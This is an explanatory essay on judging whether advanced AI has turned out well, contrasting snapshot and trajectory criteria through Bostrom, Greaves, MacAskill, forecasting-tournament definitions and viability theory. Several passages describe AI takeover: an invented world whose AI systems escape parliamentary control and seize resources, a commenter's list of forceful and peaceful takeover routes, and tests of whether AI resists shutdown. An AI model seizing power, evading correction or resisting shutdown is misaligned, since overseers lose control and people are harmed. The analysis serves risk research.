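# Judging how AI has turned out: the state of the world at one moment versus its trajectory

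## Two ways to judge an outcome: present state and direction

People can use two different criteria to judge whether advanced artificial intelligence has turned out well. A *snapshot criterion* considers only how good the world is at one chosen time. A *trajectory criterion* considers where the world is heading, or can still go, from that time. The two usually agree, since a healthy and peaceful society tends to have decent prospects. They disagree when a society's wealth and its ability to steer its future change at different speeds, which could easily happen during a large technological transition.

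Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. Alignment is the task of making such systems pursue what people intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of its potential.

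We can compare two invented worlds, each twenty years after the arrival of superintelligence. In the first, Plenty, average income is ten times what it was before. Doctors cure most cancers, no country has fought a war for fifteen years, and nine in ten people say they are satisfied with their lives. AI systems run the farms, the power grid, the ministries and the army. Parliament still meets, but it can no longer change the systems' instructions. Each year the systems assign a little more land and electricity to their own data centres, and in sixty years too little will remain to feed anyone.

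In the second world, Hardship, failures in the power grid and the banks during the transition halved average income. The government rations food. Life expectancy is 62, lower than before the transition, but it has risen by four months in each of the past six years. Engineers can shut down or retrain any AI system in use, voters have removed two governments, and the courts enforce rulings against the largest AI company.

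Suppose that, on a welfare scale from 0 to 10, Plenty scores 9 at year twenty and Hardship scores 4. By year eighty Plenty has fallen to 0 and Hardship, if it keeps its course, has risen to 8. Judged at year twenty, Plenty is five points ahead on a snapshot criterion but far behind on a trajectory criterion. A snapshot at year eighty would also put Hardship first, but by then nobody could use the result to help Plenty. The example is easier than any real case because it stipulates the futures of both worlds, which a real judge would have to infer.

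### Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe

Much of the case for judging by direction comes from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Most earlier discussion of existential risk focused on extinction. Bostrom argued that other outcomes could waste about as much of the future, and sorted them by their relation to *technological maturity*, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. He uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including any successors to our species.

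| Class | What happens | Forms it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Collapse without recovery; a plateau; repeated collapse |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity with faults that nobody can later repair, and most of the possible value never appears | "Unconsummated": people never put the technology to good use. "Ephemeral": they do at first, but decline is unavoidable |
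| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events destroy them for good | |

Of these, only extinction can be fully observed at a single date, and only after it has happened. A judge can observe that technology has stopped advancing, but the definition of stagnation includes the word "never," so it also requires a claim about all later time. That claim calls for caution because, as Bostrom argues, a plateau or a cycle of collapses is less likely to continue the longer the period considered. Something eventually breaks the pattern, leading to either maturity or extinction.

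Flawed realisation is harder still to judge, because it can come with great wealth. One of Bostrom's examples is a future in which machines replace people but have no conscious experience. Output would be enormous, but there would arguably be nobody to enjoy it. A judge who measured production would rate that world highly. One who could measure experience would find the fault immediately but still not know whether anyone could correct it. Even a perfect measurement of present welfare would not detect ephemeral realisation, because the initial state is excellent by definition. Bostrom suggests that this outcome could result from divisions already present when humanity reaches technological maturity. Humanity splits into rival factions, cannot reunite, and loses its prospects to war, ruthless competition among machine intelligences, or a race for space in which the competitors burn up the resources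 they are racing for. Plenty is a similar case on a smaller scale.

Even a trajectory criterion can miss subsequent ruination. The prospects really are good at the date of judgement, so a favourable verdict is correct on the evidence even if history later goes badly. Bostrom thinks such ruin may be improbable once the setup is right, because a mature civilisation would have spread beyond one planet, have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and foresee trouble better than people do now. On his account, the main remaining source of ruin might be hostile intelligence from outside.

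Human survival also isn't enough to show that AI has turned out well. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* discusses whether an existential catastrophe has to look catastrophic, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which it might not. A misaligned superintelligence takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but it conserves humans much as we conserve giant pandas, so a census would not reveal the catastrophe.

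A catastrophe can also happen before the visible disaster. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. The eruption is the visible disaster, but most of the damage happened at the takeover, which was a case of lock-in (an event after which the long-run form of some feature of the world is much less uncertain).

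If escape from the regime is unlikely but possible, the phrase "where the world can still go" needs a more exact meaning. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares several, using the test case of a global dictatorship that leaves about a 1% chance of overthrow. We can give a free and flourishing future a value of 100 and a permanent dictatorship a value of 0, and assume for simplicity that the good future was certain before the takeover.

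- If a world's potential is the value of the *best future still possible*, the takeover changes nothing. The best possible future is worth 100 before and 100 after.
- If potential is *expected value*, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities, it falls from 100 to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1.
- If potential is expected value *on the assumption that humanity acts as well as it can*, the loss may again disappear from view. Greaves rejects this reading because many of the worst scenarios are bad precisely because people will not act that way.

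The second reading gives the sensible answer, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed a definition of this kind, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. This definition also handles later changes. If the 1% chance disappears, the world suffers a second catastrophe, and if the rebels win, expected value jumps back up, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a "eucatastrophe". A trajectory criterion therefore has to weigh futures by how likely they are, and give little weight to the mere existence of a way out.

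The present still matters when we judge outcomes by expected value. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment, after which everything returns to normal. She calls the case unrealistic, but the loss could be as large as that from extinction, and someone who arrived afterwards and judged only the trajectory would miss it. A more ordinary reason to keep snapshots is that anyone can excuse present misery by promising a better future, and measurements of how people are living now are a check on that promise.

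### Sustainable states and sustainable trajectories

A trajectory criterion seems to require knowing which futures are good. Bostrom replies that uncertainty about this is a reason to care about direction. Present ideas of what is valuable may be confused, and people may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, it is very valuable to keep options open and to preserve and improve the ability to recognise what is good and steer toward it.

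Bostrom describes the position he would like humanity to reach. It would have much better knowledge and judgement, a much greater ability to solve problems of global coordination, and far more technology and resources, and its values would be uncorrupted or improved. Coordination and technology would make more futures possible. With better knowledge, people could predict what each would be like, and with sound values, they would want the good ones. He also imagines a reliable genie who grants humanity one wish for its future. Even if everybody agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal but turned out to be dismally flawed. MacAskill's "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, is a similar idea.

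By this standard, Hardship has an advantage over Plenty whatever the right theory of value turns out to be, because its people, unlike Plenty's, can find out that they were wrong and do something about it.

However, more capability is not always an improvement. Bostrom compares discovery to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, which is a technology that is easy to make, causes extreme harm, and allows no effective defence. A civilisation that keeps making discoveries before it has learned to coordinate may eventually be ruined by one that a better prepared civilisation would have survived. Whether the same gains in technology, insight and coordination are safe or fatal can therefore depend on their order, which a judge would miss by adding them up at one date.

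Bostrom distinguishes a *sustainable state*, in which a society could remain for some time, from a *sustainable trajectory*, a course of development with a high probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He illustrates the difference with the example of a rocket.

1. On the launch pad, the rocket is in a fairly sustainable state. It can stand there for a long time, although wind and weather will destroy it in the end.
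2. In mid-air it is in an unsustainable state. The engines are burning and the fuel will soon run out.
3. In space it is in a sustainable state again, and can drift weightless for a very long time.

Suppose the crew become worried about fuel in mid-air. They could reduce thrust until the rocket hovers. It would then burn less fuel per second and could stay where it is for longer, so by one measure its state would be more sustainable. But hovering still uses fuel without adding height or speed, and the rocket will fall to the ground when the tank is empty. To reach space, the crew must keep enough thrust to escape the Earth's gravity, which means burning fuel faster and making the present state less sustainable for a while. An inspector who compared only fuel gauges at one moment would prefer the hovering rocket to the climbing one.

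Bostrom compares the present human condition to a rocket in mid-air. The analogy shows that an improvement in a measure of present sustainability can lower the chance of ever reaching safety, and that a worsening can raise it. It doesn't help us tell whether a society that is using up its reserves is moving toward safety or just wasting them. Engineers know how to calculate a rocket's best rate of fuel consumption, but Bostrom concedes that the problem of minimising existential risk has no known solution.

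Bostrom applies the same reasoning to the period just after technological maturity, when a judge might be most tempted to assess the outcome. A civilisation would start with one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of the solar system, and would need billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain. Almost all the value would come later, so the initial setup matters far more than early output, and a temporary dip in welfare could be worth accepting for a slightly better setup. On that scale, he calls a delay of several million years brief. Readers who do not think that value adds up across astronomical populations can reject the scale and still accept that setup matters more than early output, which already holds for Plenty over sixty years.

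### False reassurance and false alarm

A judge can make two errors: *false reassurance*, which is calling a world good when its path leads to ruin, and *false alarm*, which is calling a world bad when its hardship is temporary. A snapshot criterion leads to false reassurance in Plenty and false alarm in Hardship.

False reassurance wastes the time in which people could still have acted. In Plenty, a correct verdict at year twenty comes too late, because parliament has already lost control. The damaging mistake came earlier, perhaps at year eight, when incomes were rising and legislators could still have changed the systems' instructions but saw no reason to. Bostrom gives a deliberately conservative estimate of what such a mistake puts at stake. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length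 lie ahead. The figure matters morally only if future lives count about as much as present ones, which some philosophers deny.

Expecting conditions to improve can also be falsely reassuring. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has made life grim for almost everyone, a resistance movement forms, and people reasonably expect to win within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the regime's inner circle knows. Someone in that world who judged its trajectory on the best public evidence would conclude that the misery was temporary, and would be wrong. Greaves also notes that somebody speaking shortly after a takeover could not be certain whether it was permanent.

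False alarms cost whatever people give up in response. *Beyond Existential Risk* contains an example that allows a calculation. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk entirely, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, and so reduce the value of civilisation at all later times by 5%. The change in expected value from an action *x*, compared with a baseline *b*, is

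(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>),

where P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Setting the baseline value K<sub>b</sub> at 100 gives (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4. The world government makes things worse even though the danger is real. Had the danger been imaginary, the first term would be zero and the loss would be the full 5.

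Delaying superintelligence can also harm people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year, many of which an aligned superintelligence might prevent. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it does not kill everyone. Launching it immediately rather than never then raises life expectancy if the probability *x* of universal death satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means any *x* below about 97%. That threshold deliberately excludes future generations, assumes very optimistic medical progress, and compares only "now" with "never". When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and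 safety progress is slow. A delay prompted by an alarm may therefore be justified despite the deaths that occur during it, but not if the alarm is false and the delay makes nothing safer. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

False alarms are usually the easier error to recover from. A government can lift a ban, and a delayed technology can still arrive, though too late for the people who died in the meantime. The exception is a false alarm that provokes a permanent response. Bostrom warned in a 2013 paper that people could use speculative fears to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties. If the leaders of Hardship declared its poverty a terminal emergency and permanently suspended elections, they would destroy the feature that made its future promising.

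A judge can start by writing down the verdict and the date it applies to. The next step is to sort the possible states of the world by where they can still lead, then test whether the present one is already locked in. The judge can then choose indicators that give information about direction and decide how long to collect data. The last step is to check the verdict against both errors before announcing it.

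## Writing down what counts as a good outcome, and by when

To judge how AI has turned out, people first have to decide what counts as a good or bad outcome. Forecasters have already had to do this in writing, because nobody can score a prediction about a "catastrophe" without defining the word. Their definitions differ in what they measure and in their *time clause*, which sets when the outcome must happen and how long it must last. People who measure the same thing can reach opposite verdicts if they use different time clauses.

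### Deaths and extinction by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range political and economic questions, and 89 experts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as any fall in world population below 5,000. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause each by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

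A census could settle either question. But the five-year clause only sets how quickly the deaths must happen, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the result. Suppose a war between AI-run armies kills 12% of humanity in two years, and within a generation the survivors build a freer and safer society than before. This still counts as a catastrophe under the definition. Suppose instead that AI kills 2% of people every year, while births only balance the other deaths. The loss over any five years is 9.6%, just under the threshold, but after fifty years the population has fallen by almost two thirds. Anyone who used the definition to judge how AI has turned out could therefore be too pessimistic about the war and miss the seriousness of the slow decline.

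The closing date can mislead too. If superintelligence arrived in Plenty in 2030 and the food ran out eighty years later, the last people would die in about 2110, so a question about extinction that closed in 2100 would resolve as "no".

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. For catastrophe, the experts' estimate was only about four times the superforecasters' 2.13%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although the organisers gave both sides incentives to share their best arguments.

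Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. This measures how well people understand each other's opinions. There is little evidence so far on whether it also measures accuracy about the distant future.

### A collapse that lasts a million years

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes 22 participants in two camps of 11. The sceptical camp had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned camp had domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks in April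 and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute chose the camps because they disagreed strongly, so their forecasts are not a survey of expert opinion.

Existential catastrophe, in this study, meant either human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualified if it began before 2100 and met one of two conditions without interruption for at least a million years:

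- world GDP stayed below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars
- the human population stayed below 1 million

World GDP in 2022 was about $100 trillion, so the first condition describes an economy about a hundredth of that size. A million years is more than three times as long as our species has existed. Requiring the collapse to last that long excludes almost any hardship from which people recover, even a dark age of 900,000 years. People alive in 2100 could count half a million survivors, but to call it a collapse under this definition they would have to predict that the number would stay low. The definition is therefore a trajectory criterion, even though it uses ordinary economic and population figures.

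At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Arguments made during the project do not fully explain even this small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

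The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could operate autonomously and resist shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

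A longer horizon made much more difference. The institute also asked both camps about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. It counted any of these outcomes as severe harm: extinction, a 50% fall in population caused by misaligned AI, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
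|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

The ratio between the camps falls from 167 to 1.3, although the gap in percentage points only halves. The longer horizon does not explain the whole drop in the ratio, because the thousand-year survey also included milder outcomes. A survey after the earlier tournament allows a cleaner comparison, since only the date changed. Participants were told to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and estimated the chance of human extinction. Superforecasters gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while experts gave 6% and 7%, so the extra century reduced the ratio from six to a little over two.

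Much of the dispute about 2100 therefore seems to be about timing. The collaboration also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned camp's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A deadline of 2100 falls after the concerned camp expects this change but long before the sceptics do.

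The camps also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Many participants said they could not confidently predict distent events, so the thousand-year figures deserve less weight than their near agreement might suggest. The sceptics did not consider their own forecasts reassuring. One argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

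### Takeovers that leave the economy intact

When the institute published these results, a commenter in the online discussion objected that its definition covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers that he expected. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse after a typical takeover. He expected rapid growth, and he thought that whoever held power would probably keep some humans alive. His examples included the following:

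- AI systems seize power by force and kill hundreds of millions of people or more. They leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which is still enough to support an enormous population.
- AI systems gain control of an AI company, ally themselves with a powerful country and gradually take it over. At no point does mass killing help them.
- AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully, respect most property, and end up owning nearly everything.
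- AI systems kill all but a few people, preserve some of the dead in cold storage, and later restore a human population. Numbers fall below a million, but not for a million years.

Someone who shared this view and put the chance of such a takeover at 40% would report only 10% on the institute's question. A reader who took 10% as that person's whole estimate of the danger would greatly underestimate how much danger the person sees.

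The institute replied that it had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which describes an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After several interviews, its researchers could not find satisfactory tests for lost potential or for an "unrecoverable dystopia". Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered. As a check, the researchers had asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity, and the camps' answers still differed widely.

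The check works well against the worry that the definition required too many deaths, but it helps little with the second and third examples, where hardly anyone has to die. However, the concerned participants gave mass death a high probability, so they evidently did not share the commenter's picture of a typical takeover, as he acknowledged. His "quarter" is one person's estimate, but the definition has this gap whatever the true fraction is.

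He suggested asking instead whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. That test needs no million-year clause, and an investigator could try to apply it on a particular day. But it needs another condition, because people might deliberately hand power to AI successors that share their values. The commenter proposed counting only systems that nobody chose as successors, or that turned out importantly different from what the people who chose them wanted. The institute's question about displacement had the same weakness, because it would count a world in which people willingly follow AI advisers who represent their interests. The researchers agreed that this need not be a bad outcome.

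### A share of the best possible future

Success can also be defined relative to the best that the world could have achieved. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an outcome "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the maximum attainable "cosmopolitan" value and existing humans escape death and any other awful fate. Cosmopolitan value is roughly value that doesn't depend on benefiting humans in particular. The maximum is what AI could have achieved by correctly carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

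Traders on this market assume an okay outcome and bet on the reason for it, so their prices don't measure the chance of one. The leading answer, at 17%, was that some simple method of training AI to be kind would just work. Yudkowsky warns that listing many routes to success makes success look more likely than it is.

The definition sets no date for judging the outcome, so there is no set point at which traders can be paid. A world that in 2060 appears to be heading for 50% of its potential might finish with 5%. In principle, traders would have to wait for the whole future and then compare it with a better one that never happened. The condition about existing humans is easier to check and protects people alive today, but Yudkowsky relaxes it in one case. If civilisation collapses before powerful AGI is built and a wiser civilisation replaces it, the outcome can still count as okay even if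 many people alive now have died.

Some readers of the market objected to the threshold. One asked why 20% should be okay when 0.00002% is not, since either would be a vast improvement on the present. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of star systems within our reach at about 10<sup>22</sup>, so if value were proportional to star systems, 0.00002% would still mean 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> of them. Another reader replied that people who received so little might feel differently once they learned they could have had a million times more. One defender of the 20% line called it arbitrary and personal. No measurement could show that 20% is the right threshold, so it is useful only if the judge says openly that it expresses a preference.

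### Viatopia as a verdict on an intermediate state

MacAskill's idea of viatopia lets us judge a society partway along, without waiting for the end of history. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. An outcome means the whole history of a society, so a good result that a dictator achieved by seizing power might not qualify. A highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign the probabilities. Such an observer would recognize the secret dictatorship in Greaves's example, although the public would not.

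If the best feasible outcome has a value of 100, a society with a 60% chance of reaching 90, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 54 and is a viatopia. A society with a 55% chance of reaching 100 and a 45% chance of extinction also qualifies, which may surprise readers who expect a viatopia to be safe. A society certain to reach 45 does not qualify. For moral views that do not put numbers on value, MacAskill offers another version that requires a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The society with a 45% chance of extinction would fail this version, because its 55% chance of the best outcome is not a very high probability.

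A judge can ask at any date whether a society is a viatopia, and the society need not remain one for any fixed period. MacAskill and Ord earlier promoted the "long reflection", a stable and safe period in which humanity would debate what a good future is. MacAskill now treats this as one possible form of viatopia, but thinks it unwise to require a long period of reflection because superintelligence might complete the reflection quickly.

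To suggest what such a society would contain, MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls's "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, are things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill's *societal* primary goods are things that would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for:

- material abundance
- advanced science and technology
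- enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that destroy more than anyone wins
- institutions that let people benefit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He adds conditions that help a society steer:

- a wide variety of futures remain possible
- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values
- better arguments and ideas win collective debates over time
- decision-making helps people achieve what they value
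- these arrangements are stable enough to resist being overturned easily

Plenty has abundance, technology and peace, but it has a high risk of catastrophe and can no longer change course, whereas Hardship is poor but still can. MacAskill calls his list provisional and gives the items no weights, so the list alone isn't enough to rank the two worlds. Simply counting items might even give Plenty too much credit.

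MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopianism describes an ideal final society and aims for it, but past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, often look dystopian to later readers. Protopianism deals with the most urgent problems one at a time. The term comes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, and the philosopher Karl Popper earlier called the same approach "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill sees a lot of merit in it, but expects superintelligence to create many huge problems at once. People would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Solving whichever problem looked most urgent could bring quick benefits but make the long-run outcome worse.

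Several commenters doubted that viatopia gave enough guidance. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. He also noted that the list omits concentrations of wealth and power. MacAskill's essay partly answers the first point by arguing that lost walkers can sensibly climb to higher ground without knowing their destination. This works for goods that serve almost any purpose, such as a low risk of catastrophe. It works less well for a condition such as "better arguments win", because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Wei Dai, who raised this problem, thought that solving it might require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy. The formal definition is also hard to test, because nobody has a way to measure the 99.99th percentile of possible futures.

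Another commenter, Simon, suggested relying mainly on markets. If governments prevented any one superintelligence from dominating and taxed activities that harm third parties, a good future would emerge without anyone designing it. He took the theorems of welfare economics to mean that markets without failures maximise social welfare. Ord replied that the first theorem guarantees only Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. An economy can be efficient in this sense even if one person thrives while eight billion are miserable. Under the second theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, but only after a transfer of wealth that may have to be enormous. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential, but still thought that existing institutions might be able to provide it as the economy grew.

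That proposal is more concrete than viatopia, because officials can measure market shares and collect taxes. But markets could function well even during the peaceful takeover that worried the institute's critic, in which AI systems respect property rights and gradually acquire almost everything. Anyone using Simon's proposal to judge outcomes would need a separate test of who controls the economy and whether voters can still change its rules.

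### Whether a yes-or-no verdict is enough

Forecasting questions usually need a yes or a no. A single yes or no on how AI has turned out would lose little information if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and argues against it. The paper uses its arguments to challenge the rule that altruists should simply maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but they also apply to verdicts on AI. For instance, a permanent dictator might want the worst future, the best one, or anything in between.

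One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best. People with vast wealth might run out of selfish uses for it and spend the rest on doing good. The paper replies that some selfish desires have no limit, such as a wish for the longest possible life, and that generous people can have mistaken values and might, for example, use whole galaxies to build temples to a favoured god.

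Another defence is that value has an upper limit. A hundred billion free and happy people on a healthy Earth might already be close to the best possible future, so almost any world that survived would count as a success. But suffering seems to have no similar limit. If some groups created happiness and others created misery, the total value could fall almost anywhere.

The best use of resources may instead be more than a thousand times as valuable as ordinary uses, which would make everything short of the best close to worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes no position on this. It points out that even if this is true, different groups may divide space among themselves. If people who choose the best use control 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of its possible value.

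Uncertainty also counts against a two-valued verdict. Suppose a judge gives equal credence to the view that the future will be worth either 0 or 100 and the view that every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The chance of a value between 10 and 90 is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, which is too large to ignore. A defender of Dichotomy could reply that Dichotomy should dominate the calculation because the stakes are much higher if it is true. The paper answers that this way of comparing theories would give even more weight to wilder theories with higher stakes, without end.

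These arguments do not rule out thresholds. A government deciding whether to suspend an AI system needs a line at which it will act. But Yudkowsky's 20% line puts a future worth 21% in the same class as one worth 95%, and in a different class from one worth 19%. A judge can keep these differences visible by publishing the estimate along with the yes or no.

### A specimen verdict

The definitions leave different parts of the time clause open.

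| Definition | Date | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in the 2022 tournament | By 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Deaths within five years; recovery makes no difference |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Begins before 2100 | At least a million years without a break |
| "Okay" outcome | None | The whole future |
| Viatopia | Any date the judge chooses | No minimum |

A usable verdict should name a feature of the world, a threshold, a date and a duration. For example:

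> On 1 January 2050 we will say that AI has turned out well so far if elected governments can shut down or retrain every AI system that runs food supplies, electricity or armed forces. In each of these sectors, at least 95% of shutdown and retraining orders since 1 January 2045, including surprise tests, must have taken full effect within 30 days. People's average rating of their own lives must have stayed at 4 out of 10 or higher over the same period. An independent panel must also estimate at least a 90% chance that governments will keep this control until 2100. We will publish the panel's estimate and every measurement, whatever the result.

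The feature is control over essential AI systems, with a minimum level of well-being so that nobody can excuse misery by pointing to good prospects. That minimum, 4, comes from the institute's thousand-year survey. The other numbers are illustrative, and the right length for the measurement period depends on how much the data fluctuate. A surprise test could also expose a loss of control concealed in official reports.

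If both imaginary worlds reached year twenty on the chosen date, Plenty would fail because its parliament can no longer change the systems' instructions. Hardship would just meet the minimum for well-being, and would pass if its shutdown orders worked and the panel expected its courts and elections to survive. The panel could not measure on that date whether the courts and elections would survive, though it could measure every other condition. To estimate their survival, it would need to know which futures Hardship could still reach and which it could still avoid.

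## Sorting states of the world by where they can still lead

Viability theory is the mathematics of keeping a changing system within chosen limits, and it gives exact meanings to "can still reach" and "can still avoid". Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed it, and researchers have applied it to fisheries, forests and climate policy. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) added a distinction between what happens if people carry on as usual and what they could achieve by acting differently. Someone judging how AI has turned out can use both ideas to sort states of the world by their possible futures as well as by how good they are now.

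### The viability kernel and the capture basin

A *state* is a list of numbers that describes a system at one moment. The state space, X, contains every state the system could be in. The *dynamics* are the rules by which the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the state, u is the action people are taking, and f gives the speed and direction of change. A policy chooses an action for every moment. One action, u<sub>0</sub>, is carrying on as usual, and the *default dynamics* are the changes that result from it. Every other available action is *management*. Somebody must also divide X into a *desirable region*, X<sup>+</sup>, and an undesirable remainder, X<sup>−</sup>. Heitzig and colleagues picture humanity in a boat on a river with a sunny side and a dark side. The boat drifts by default, and the crew can row, but some currents are too strong for them.

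The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some course of action keeps the world acceptable forever. If U is the full set of actions,

Viab<sub>U</sub>(X<sup>+</sup>) = {x<sub>0</sub> : some policy keeps x(t) in X<sup>+</sup> at every time t ≥ 0}.

A state outside the kernel may be good today, but whatever people do, the system will leave the desirable region within a finite time.

The *capture basin* of a target Z is the set of states from which people can reach Z. A judge can also require the route to stay inside some region Y:

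Capt<sub>U</sub><sup>Y</sup>(Z) = {x<sub>0</sub> : some policy brings x(t) into Z at a finite time T and keeps it in Y until then}.

If any route will do, Y is the whole state space and we can leave it out.

A polluted lake shows what the kernel adds to an ordinary measurement. In Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, a committee of farmers and local officials wants to keep a lake clean without closing the farms. The state has two variables, the phosphorus concentration P and the inflow of phosphorus L. The lake counts as clean while P is at most 1.4, and the farms need L to be at least 0.1. The farmers can raise or lower L by no more than 0.9 per unit of time. With the settings in one of the paper's examples, the concentration changes at the rate

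dP/dt = L − 0.7P + P<sup>8</sup>/(1 + P<sup>8</sup>).

The middle term is phosphorus that sinks or flows out, and the last is phosphorus that the lake recycles into the water.

Suppose two such lakes both have a concentration of 1.0. In one, the inflow is 0.2, so the concentration is steady (0.2 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0). The farmers can cut the inflow to 0.1, and the water will get cleaner. In the other, the inflow is 1.2 and the concentration is rising at 1.0 per unit of time. Even if the farmers cut the inflow as fast as they can, the concentration passes 1.4 after about 0.4 units of time, while the inflow is still above 0.8. Water samples from the two lakes would look the same, but only the lake with the low inflow is in the viability kernel.

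### Shelters, lakes, abysses and other classes

In *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues expressed Heitzig's classes as kernels and capture basins so that a computer could find them. They start from two kernels. The *shelter* is the kernel when people always carry on as usual, and the *manageable region* is the kernel when people may use any available action. The *upstream* is the capture basin of the shelter. In the table, ∩ means "and also in" and a minus sign means "leaving out".

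| Class | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Viab<sub>{u<sub>0</sub>}</sub>(X<sup>+</sup>) | Good, and stays good without any special effort |
| Glade | Capt<sub>U</sub><sup>X+</sup>(Shelter) − Shelter | Good, and people can reach a shelter without a bad period |
| Lake | Manageable ∩ Upstream − Shelter − Glade | Good, and people can keep it good by effort, but can reach a shelter only through a bad period |
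| Backwater | Manageable − Upstream | Good, and people can keep it good by effort, but can never reach a shelter |
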